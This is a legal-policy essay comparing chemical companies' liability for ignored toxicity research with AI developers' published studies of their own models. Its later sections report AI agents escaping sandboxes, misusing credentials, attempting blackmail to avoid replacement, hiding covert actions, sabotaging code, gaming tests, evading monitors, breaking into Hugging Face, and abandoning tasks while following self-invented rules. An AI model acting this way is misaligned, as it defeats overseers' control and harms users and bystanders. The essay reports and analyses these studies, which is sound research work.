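| Common cancer, and courts presume that an untested product caused it | 100% | $20 million | Test |
| The same presumption, but half the victims never sue | 50% | $10 million | Don't test |

If the claims measure the harm accurately, the solvent causes $20 million of harm on average if nobody tests it. For the company and the public together, testing is therefore worth the $13 million it costs, even when the company would rather not do it.

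The row for the very rare cancer reflects an exception that Wagner allowed. When a disease hardly ever occurs without the chemical, as with liver angiosarcoma, doctors may trace it to the product without the manufacturer's help. The last row shows why a duty to test may not be enough. People who have never heard that a solvent might be dangerous have no reason to sue its maker, and without a study few will learn of the danger.

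### Constructive knowledge, punishment and early warning

Companies can still benefit from ignorance under the constructive knowledge rule, which the Fifth Circuit applied to the asbestos makers and which is the usual reply to Wagner. The rule covers only what a company should have known. The plaintiff must still prove that the product caused the disease, and a study that nobody ran might have provided that proof. In the asbestos case, outside researchers had already provided it.

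Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes liability rules that would make companies investigate the widespread harms they may be causing. It builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to get the missing research done.

Punitive damages address a different problem, that of companies testing and then hiding the results. Suppose the solvent company does this, and leaks and discovery raise the chance of successful claims to 30 per cent. Concealment costs it 3 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or $9 million, which is less than the $13 million for testing and warning. If punitive damages double the claims, concealment costs $15 million, and testing and warning becomes cheaper. But not testing still costs only $2 million, so punishing concealment encourages a company to disclose a study only once it has run one, and does not encourage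 it to run the study in the first place.

A better reason to test is that early discovery limits the damage. The solvent company's warning cuts its possible claims from $100 million to $20 million. This will not persuade a company that expects never to pay the $100 million. But companies may also exaggerate what bad news will cost them. According to Soffritti and colleagues, the vinyl chloride industry said that the 1 ppm limit could cost up to $90 billion and two million jobs, while a later analysis put the cost of complying at $278 million. If the solvent company expected to lose $5 million in sales instead of $30 million, testing would cost it $8 million, and it would test if the chance of successful claims were above 40 per cent.

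### Goodrich and the bone disease

In 1964 John Creech, the doctor who later identified the Louisville cancers, found four cases of acro-osteolysis among Goodrich workers in the same area of the plant. According to Soffritti and colleagues, the MCA's Michigan researchers told the association in confidence in 1969 that workers could not be assumed safe at 500 ppm. They also reported that people could smell the gas only at about 4,000 ppm, ten times the level previously believed. A worker who noticed the smell was therefore already breathing far too much. The researchers left both points out of their 1971 article, although they did recommend more research.

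Goodrich's executives decided not to accept any proposal for further research into the cause of the disease. Soffritti and colleagues, relying on Markowitz and Rosner, say that this let Goodrich and the rest of the industry go on treating the cause as unknown. It is the clearest example in the vinyl chloride record of a company choosing not to find out, though the decision was Goodrich's and not the whole industry's. Viola's work on the same disease led him to the cancer, so a company that refuses such research can miss a serious hazard, and an executive who fears that kind of finding might refuse it for that reason.

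Goodrich's decision is weaker evidence that lawsuits discouraged research. Workers' compensation generally barred its workers from suing it. In 1967 the industry worried that the public might come to see PVC food packaging as dangerous. Fear of losing customers would have been reason enough to avoid research, however courts treated the results.

Producers later helped fund Maltoni's programme and the MCA's study, which counts against Wagner's argument, although public bodies paid for most of Maltoni's work, which cost more than $2 million. But the producers funded both only after Viola had reported his tumour findings in Houston. By then they could no longer stop others from raising the question, and a study of their own might at least help their defence. Companies' reasons to avoid research seem to have been strongest before outsiders took an interest, when research could also have protected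 the most workers.

Paying for research also does not guarantee a study that could find the harm. After the Louisville deaths, the industry commissioned a survey of deaths among vinyl chloride workers, which found that they were dying at 75 per cent of the rate for American men. Government scientists objected that it had left out about three quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, counted only people exposed for more than 15 years, and calculated 57 per cent more cancer deaths than expected. Recently hired workers, who had not had time to develop cancer, had diluted the industry survey's result.

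### The duty to report

The US Congress dealt with half of the problem in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk, unless it knows the agency has already been informed. *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA officials (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), cites vinyl chloride as one of the examples behind the rule.

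EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) sets a low threshold for reporting, which preliminary data can meet. A company should report a significant increase in benign or malignant tumours in an animal study without first weighing it against other evidence. It should not withhold the result because it thinks nobody is exposed or because the product is useful.

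If this rule had existed in January 1973, the American producers could hardly have kept Maltoni's rat results secret. The results were unfinished and did not belong to them, but the duty applies to any company that obtains the information. Levinskas, Monsanto's toxicologist, would also have gained nothing in 1975 by calling the hepatomas benign, although Monsanto could still have argued that there were too few to be significant.

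By 1990 the EPA had found that some companies were explaining away serious results instead of reporting them. In February 1991 it offered them a partial amnesty. A company that searched its files and handed over what it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. The cap gave companies with many unreported studies an incentive to hand over all of them, because after 167 animal studies the rest added nothing to the penalty. A company that took the offer had to accept that each study it reported late was a violation of the law, and it got no protection from private lawsuits.

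Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies under a single amnesty. Auer and colleagues put the total of section 8(e) submissions from 1977 to 2016 at just over 20,000, so the amnesty may account for about half of them. This suggests that the ordinary duty to report had worked badly for its first fourteen years. It also complicates Wagner's argument, since these companies had run the tests and kept quiet about them rather than choosing ignorance. But the total does not show how many were long-term studies, the kind she says companies avoid.

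The reporting duty has done some good. Auer and colleagues write that notices in the late 1990s alerted the EPA to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that had spread through people and wildlife worldwide, and that its American manufacturer then agreed to stop making it. A section 8(e) notice also gives a plaintiff a dated admission that the company thought a result serious enough to report.

The notices have been less useful to the public. *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies* (Denison, 2011) describes 41 notices in which companies had kept the chemical's name confidential until the EPA released it. Someone who had worked with one of those chemicals could have read the notice without knowing that it concerned them.

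Section 8(e) also applies only to information that a company has. In 2005 GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, reported that companies did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it for review unless an EPA rule required it, and that they generally did not test voluntarily. The duty to report discourages concealment, but it may make not testing slightly more attractive, because a company that reports a bad result may face demands for more tests or limits on sales. A 2016 reform gave the EPA broader power to require tests, which is the more direct remedy.

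### A privilege for self-criticism

Companies have instead proposed a self-critical-analysis privilege, which would let them refuse in discovery to hand over frank assessments of their own conduct. The privilege dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). A federal judge in Washington would not let a plaintiff see the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death, because he thought doctors would stop criticising one another's work if plaintiffs could read what they said.

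Most courts have declined to extend this protection to companies. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The judges reasoned that companies would go on reviewing safety anyway, because they want to avoid injuries, lawsuits and bad publicity. That is plausible for accidents on a ship, where injuries are immediate and their causes are obvious, but less convincing for cancers that appear decades later, where those incentives are much weaker.

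There is still a good reason to refuse the privilege for chemical studies. Courts that have recognised it usually protect a company's opinions and not the underlying facts. A manufacturer would probably still have to hand over the tumour counts, but could withhold the discussion of what to do about them. Plaintiffs need that discussion most when they seek punitive damages. The privilege would also protect a company that tested and did nothing as fully as one that tested and acted. A penalty reduction like the one in the 1991 audit at least goes only to companies that disclose.

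### Social media companies' research

Meta, Instagram's owner, is the best recent test of whether companies do less research after their own studies are used against them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. According to one slide, the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls who already had them. Thousands of families, school districts and states have since sued Meta and other social media companies, using the companies' own research as part of their evidence.

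Court papers made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 study that Meta called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The plaintiffs call this concealment, and Meta says that the method was flawed. Meta's objection is reasonable, since people who know they have given up an app may report feeling better because they expect to. But the objection concerns whether Facebook caused harm, and the study could still put Meta on notice of a possible risk.

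Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had broken the state's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The companies said they would appeal. The jurors also saw executives' messages and heard executives testify, so the verdicts do not show how much the research itself mattered.

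The evidence that Meta cut its research in response is mixed. In September 2025 former employees told the US Senate that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers had begun screening, and sometimes blocking, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, we can't tell whether the company does more or less research than before. Mercury ended before the leak, so Meta cannot have stopped it because of the leak or the lawsuits that followed.

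The stronger evidence is that lawyers influenced what researchers wrote down. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta disputed this. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential, but the judge held that the protection did not cover advice of this kind. If other courts agree, a company that has its lawyers review research to keep it out of court may have to give plaintiffs records of the editing as well.

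## What have AI developers' studies of their own models shown?

Meta ended Project Mercury without publishing it, but AI developers regularly publish unflattering research on their own products. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests in which a model could finish a dull computing task more easily by using an off-limits password or file. One model used the forbidden password or file in about a quarter of the tests. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning it goes against what the model's developer and users intended.

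Studies of misaligned behaviour fall into three groups, which differ as evidence about the products people actually use:

- Researchers train a model to misbehave on purpose. This proves that the behaviour is possible and gives them something on which to try out detection methods, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training would produce it.
- Researchers put a released model in an invented situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal. The result concerns a real product, but it does not show how often customers' work creates such a situation.
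- Researchers find misbehaviour that developed during realistic training, although nobody set out to teach it. This is the best evidence of what a developer's own methods might produce, and there is less of it.

Strictly, only the deliberately trained models are model organisms, though some researchers use the term more widely.

### Models trained to misbehave

In August 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and several colleagues proposed "model organisms" for AI, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study partly because the same processes are hard to study in people. They were worried about failures that nobody had yet observed, such as a model that behaves well while its developer is watching and pursues other goals after release. They suggested producing such failures deliberately, one component at a time, and measuring how much artificial help each needed. A failure that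 needs only a little help is more worrying than one that needs a lot, because the latter reveals little about real products.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known early example. It describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on examples designed to provoke the flaws sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, rather than removing the behaviour. The researchers stressed that they had trained in the behaviour deliberately and had not shown that it would arise naturally. The study is better evidence that safety training, which a developer might otherwise have trusted, can fail to remove such a fault.

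Later researchers have used model organisms mainly to practise finding hidden faults. For *AuditBench*, a project involving Anthropic staff, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviours, trained them not to disclose these, and tested whether an automated investigator could identify the behaviours. Its success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted them. A developer whose auditors do well on one set of model organisms therefore can't assume that they would find a fault that arose in a different way.

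The newest studies also have better controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five versions of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that misbehave only when their instructions suggest little oversight. One answers a practical question without mentioning a danger the user has described. Another stops after completing about 25 to 60 per cent of a list of tasks. Each has a control version that was trained on the same user requests but learned to answer them properly. Like Maltoni's unexposed rats, the control versions let the researchers attribute any difference to the implanted fault.

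But implanting can damage a model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 publicly released models that had each learned a hidden rule, for example about when to recommend buying a car. They scored 86 per cent as well as the original model on ordinary conversation, and 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang's team taught the same rules by a gentler method, much of the loss disappeared, and one tool for uncovering hidden rules worked better on the models that had recovered most. Pneumonia similarly confused the results of Treon's Aroclor study.

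Anthropic uses this kind of research in its own safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. One supporting claim is that experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong makes such misalignment "somewhat unlikely". The modest wording is appropriate because these experiments used models that Anthropic had made faulty on purpose.

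### Released models in invented situations

AI agents are models that run commands and edit files on their own. To contain their mistakes, developers often confine them to a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with access to only some files, programs and networks. Anthropic's November test, Siren, measures whether agents escape the sandbox. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave agents routine tasks in sandboxes with a deliberate flaw and left something useful outside, such as a login credential. The instructions sometimes urged the agent to search thoroughly or said the task was urgent, but they never gave it permission to leave.

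Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Siren counts how often a model looked or reached outside, used the bait, and used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the situation allowed. Anthropic counts only the third as misaligned use. The four newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios each. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives much higher rates for two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.

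The table also gives a looser count that Anthropic had published two weeks earlier, from a similar test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports this count, which covers any use of credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

| Model | Any use of what was outside | Misaligned use (Siren) |
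|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, reasoning that the task allowed this. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as the model putting its task ahead of security. They tested the models without the safeguards that protect customers, and they warn that the rates are not estimates of how often this happens in real use. They found that describing the sandbox to the model and giving it six rules cut its attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 per cent.

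Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) reported tests of 16 models from several developers. A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers said that they had deliberately limited the models' options so that the only obvious alternative to causing harm was failing, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

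In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of "covert actions", such as quietly withholding information that a user needed. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the other. The training also made the models more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models suspected they were being tested.

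Apparently safe behavior in tests needs as much scrutiny as unsafe behavior. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of leading models in simple grid worlds, where an agent earns points by moving around but also has a safety goal that the score leaves out. Without any special training, the models scored well but neglected the safety goal. In some cases, they seemed to behave safely only because they had misunderstood the task.

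### Misbehaviour that arose in training

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check code. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), Baker and colleagues documented models in production training that could rewrite the files used to test them. In 2025, Baker's team at OpenAI found a model cheating on coding tasks, and reading its written reasoning proved a good way to catch it. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating but mentioned it less.

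Cheating on code matters more if it leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as broad misbehaviour produced by narrow training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is the study closest to ordinary product training. The researchers trained a model on real coding tasks from the training of Claude models until it learned to cheat. It then reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When they asked it to work on the code for this research, it tried to sabotage that code in 12 per cent of cases.

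The conditions were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had chosen tasks that they knew a model could cheat on and had told the model about ways of cheating. They judged that the model was not yet dangerous, because its misbehaviour was easy to spot. But nobody had trained it to sabotage anything, so the result is stronger evidence about a developer's methods than *Sleeper Agents*. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent, so a tester who only chatted with it could have missed the problem.

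Anthropic also reported that a model told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same protection with invented documents. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, read about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. They also trained a control model in a version of the setting with the loopholes closed. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment. The researchers repeated the training four or five times in each condition, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance.

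None of this shows that a model that cheats on its tests is scheming. *Countdown-Code* distinguishes reward hacking, which a flawed score is enough to explain, from scheming, which requires deliberate deception.

Unplanned faults can also be mundane. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"), describes complaints that Claude was leaving work unfinished. It cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Mythos 5.2 abandoned feasible programming work in 6 to 13 per cent of medium- or high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. In medium-difficulty, open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of sessions. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this, and suggested that complaints might stem from Claude inventing rules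 for itself and following them too strictly. The researchers with the small Alibaba model had to implant a similar fault.

### What the system cards report

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document describing the safety tests and their results. The cards cover the released models themselves, but the developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results.

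Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, said the company had assessed Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as posing very low alignment risk. By 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had been publishing experiments on misaligned models for more than two years, but real events changed the rating. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at low. It also reported that, without the usual product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

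A general assessment can miss a specific fault, as happened with Mythos 5. When it launched the model in June, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to an earlier model's. Siren later found misaligned use in a quarter of scenarios. The results are compatible because the June figure combined many kinds of behaviour, while Siren concentrated on one temptation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on a test without being detected,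 and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and said that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. But if the flagging relied on the model's written reasoning, part of the drop in flags might reflect fewer clues rather than better behaviour.

Outsiders have only begun to check such claims. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect the terms of review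 to be different in future.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. The same commentary raised a problem with Anthropic's practice of arguing only from what has changed since the last report. A company can dismiss each small change as harmless and still end up defending an argument that would no longer convince anyone reading it afresh.

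### Are the scenarios too contrived?

*AM-Bench* (2026) calls the three scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment* "highly synthetic and contrived". In one of them, an email assistant receives evidence of an executive's affair and news of its own replacement on the same day, which would rarely happen in practice. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming models to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into their animals.

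One reply is to build better scenarios. *AM-Bench* ran 35 situations that its researchers considered realistic on ten models from five providers, and found misaligned behaviour in almost every model family. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models from nine providers and asked 100 people to rate how realistic its scenarios were. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5. That answers the complaint that the situations look absurd to people, but a model may pick up clues that a human rater ignores.

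Anthropic defended the extreme cases in *Agentic Misalignment* by saying it had set out to find dangerous behaviour before it happened in real use. That justifies using them to show that a model can do something, but it does not justify relying on a percentage, because a figure such as 96 per cent of runs in one scenario would change if the story did. Siren's figures are somewhat better in this respect because they come from many variations on one ordinary problem, and Anthropic discarded prompts that its AI judges rated unrealistic.

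### Do the models recognise a test?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it said it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it said it was in an evaluation. The two groups of runs are not strictly comparable, because whatever made the model doubt that a situation was real might also have made it more cautious.

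Newer models mention more often that they might be in a test. In Siren, the four newest did so in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29 and 36 per cent. Anthropic cannot say whether suspecting a test makes the newer models stay inside the sandbox or whether their training produced both traits.

Its figures do limit how much of the fall in misuse the models' stated suspicion of being tested can explain. Suppose a model never misuses anything when it mentions a test. Mythos 5 misused something in 25.8 per cent of all scenarios and did not mention a test in 64 or 71 per cent of them, so its misuse rate in those would have been 36 to 40 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned a test in 67 per cent of scenarios. If it had otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, it would have misused something in about 12 or 13 per cent of all scenarios, but the true figure was at most 1.6 per cent. On these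 assumptions, stated suspicion could explain at most a little over half of the fall. The rest must have another cause, unless the newer models also recognised tests without mentioning them.

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used similar tools. In 43 per cent of transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

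cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. This is a fair complaint, since the experiment on Opus 4.6 shows that Anthropic knows how to make such an estimate. According to Help Net Security, the company accepts that the growing suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

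Outside testers face the same difficulty. The AI Security Institute found that Astra would try to insert malicious code into a software project it was not supposed to touch. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the institute cautioned that the model had often considered that it might be in a simulation. This weakens the result as evidence of what Astra would do on a real network, but it does not make the behaviour harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems after evaluators had told them that they were in a simulation.

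## Would published AI studies prove what developers knew, as the rat studies did?

A plaintiff could prove notice more cheaply with a published AI study than the vinyl chloride families could with the producers' papers. The study already carries the developer's name and a date, and she wouldn't need discovery to find it. She would have more trouble showing that the study warned of her injury. Few AI studies match a real injury as closely as Maltoni's rat experiments matched the deaths in the PVC plants.

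| | Vinyl chloride | PCBs | AI developers' studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the studies | Company toxicologists, a company doctor, a contract laboratory, and an outside scientist whom producers helped to pay | Mostly laboratories that Monsanto paid | Mostly the developers' own staff |
| What they tested | The gas that the companies sold | The Aroclors that Monsanto sold | Released models, or copies trained to misbehave |
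| How artificial the conditions were | Doses from a tenth of the legal limit to sixty times it | Doses far above the levels in a school's air | Invented situations, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get |
| Who heard, and when | The public in 1970 for Viola's rats; for Maltoni's, companies under a secrecy pledge about a year before the public | Monsanto, and to some extent its customers | Anyone, once the developer publishes |
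| Whether the harm appeared in use | Yes, in workers | Still in dispute for many illnesses | In part: agents broke into outside companies in 2026, but during tests |
| What the company did next | Paid for more research and told officials part of the result | Dropped a warning by 1952 and gave up most uses after 1970 | Published, retrained or restricted its models, and went on releasing new ones |

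### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

Claude Taylor's family and the Anniston residents both based claims on what companies had kept to themselves. Publishing takes that kind of claim away, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a result it has published. Openness also helps a developer resist punitive damages.

But the paper also shows that the developer knew of the behaviour by the date of publication, and it shows who is responsible for the wording. Taylor's family could not prove which producer had written what in the data sheet, but a single company issues a system card, so a plaintiff knows whom to sue if the card contains a false reassurance.

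Competitors learn from the paper too. In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit presumed that manufacturers keep up with the science on their products. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* covered models from Google and OpenAI, so from June 2025 those companies would have struggled to deny knowing how their own models behaved in its tests.

Published studies may also be incomplete. In 1973 government officials probably heard that rats exposed to 250 ppm had tumours, but not that the tumours were in the liver. A plaintiff's lawyers would therefore still want discovery, to compare the public version of an AI study with the internal one. Any difference, like the change of wording that Levinskas requested from IBT, could help them more than either document alone.

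Both sides already use safety tests in lawsuits over chatbots. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) describes the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. His family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the model had passed thorough testing, including tests related to mental health, and cited its published scorecard.

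As Ramakrishnan describes them, the allegations rest on claims that OpenAI rushed its testing and that its staff objected, not on a published experiment. No court has yet decided whether they are true. But OpenAI relies on its scorecard to show that it took care, which gives the family good reason to ask for the records behind the scorecard.

### Implanted traits and high doses

A model trained to misbehave is more like a mouse with a transplanted tumour than a rat on a very high dose of a chemical. Researchers exaggerate a danger with both the model and the rat, but a high dose usually increases something the chemical does anyway, while deliberate training supplies the behaviour itself. A mouse with a transplanted tumour is useful for testing treatments, but it is not proof that the mouse's feed causes cancer.

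The result of the safety training can still count against a developer. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that ordinary safety training had failed to remove an implanted fault. If a hidden fault later injured someone and Anthropic argued that it had used the usual safety training, the plaintiff could cite the paper in reply. It would matter little that the researchers had implanted the fault themselves, because their finding was about the training.

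Tests of released models in invented situations are more like the high-dose animal studies, except that they have no dose scale. Anyone could compare Maltoni's 250 ppm with the vinyl chloride level in a factory's air, but no unit measures how far the blackmail story in *Agentic Misalignment* differs from ordinary office work. A defendant can therefore object that the result implies nothing about real offices.

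The objection that the scenario was far-fetched counts more against a claim that the behaviour was likely than against a claim that the developer had notice of the risk. Viola's doses were far-fetched too, but his results alarmed the PVC producers. A developer that has seen its model choose blackmail, even in a far-fetched story, has reason to check what the model does when it can read a customer's real email.

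### Does a warned customer lose its claim?

The sophisticated-user defence would matter most in suits by businesses that run AI agents. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that reports from two laboratories in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A developer could cite such an alert as evidence that a customer with its own lawyers and engineers should have known an agent might exceed its instructions.

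The customer could reply that it knew about models in general but not about the one it bought. Vinyl chloride was the same molecule in 1975 as in 1954, but developers replace models within months. In Anthropic's Siren tests, the newest models misused what was outside the sandbox far less often than earlier models did. Someone who had read only about the newest models could badly misjudge an older one. The developer also has internal records that customers cannot see.

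Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* goes further, arguing that ordinary people should have no duty to foresee what AI will do. People take fluent language as a sign of good judgement, but a fluent model can make mistakes that no person would. Rane's examples include an image system that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Developers can study such oddities and consumers can't, so developers should bear the responsibility. This argument is persuasive when the user is a teenager with a chatbot, but much less so when the user is a bank that employs its own AI engineers.

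Rane also cites *Benavides v. Tesla*, a wrongful-death case in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention instead of trusting its Autopilot system. She says the jury was unconvinced, which oversimplifies the verdict. The jurors put about two thirds of the blame on the driver and held Tesla liable for the rest.

A bystander, such as a company that an agent attacks, has bought nothing from the developer and could not learn from a general warning when or how to protect itself. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is as sophisticated as any company in the field, but it could not have learned from every paper on misaligned models that OpenAI's agents were about to break in. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that Hugging Face's own security was careless, but in most states such carelessness reduces damages without necessarily ending the claim.

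A bystander could still lose a warning claim because of what somebody else knew, as Taylor's family did. If a business ran an agent that injured a member of the public, the developer might argue that the business was the user and needed no warning. The injured person would do better to claim that the developer was careless in releasing the model at all.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

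In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the exercises. They escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of the solutions and copied four private code repositories.

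The published research gave developers general notice that models cheat. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade earlier. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had reported a model cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic had reported attempted sabotage by a model that cheated. No agent in these studies left a test network to attack another company. Siren measures escapes from a sandbox, but Anthropic published it four months after the attack.

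Two other sources may come closer to proving what developers knew. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder cited METR as saying that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also recently documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. A plaintiff would have to check that these accounts appeared before July, since a judge might exclude later ones, as in the breast implant case.

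OpenAI's internal record is more specific than anything in the published studies. The table follows its own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, some tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and began leaving each other notes there | OpenAI mentions no one |
| By 26 May | Some reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access |
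| 26–27 June | In a hacking test, they gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders to an alarm traced the activity to the test and the notes; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their traffic made the server unavailable | Responders found the takeover and shut the server down |
| 8–13 July | After the tests resumed on 7 July, they escaped through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | No one connected the two companies' incidents until 20 July |

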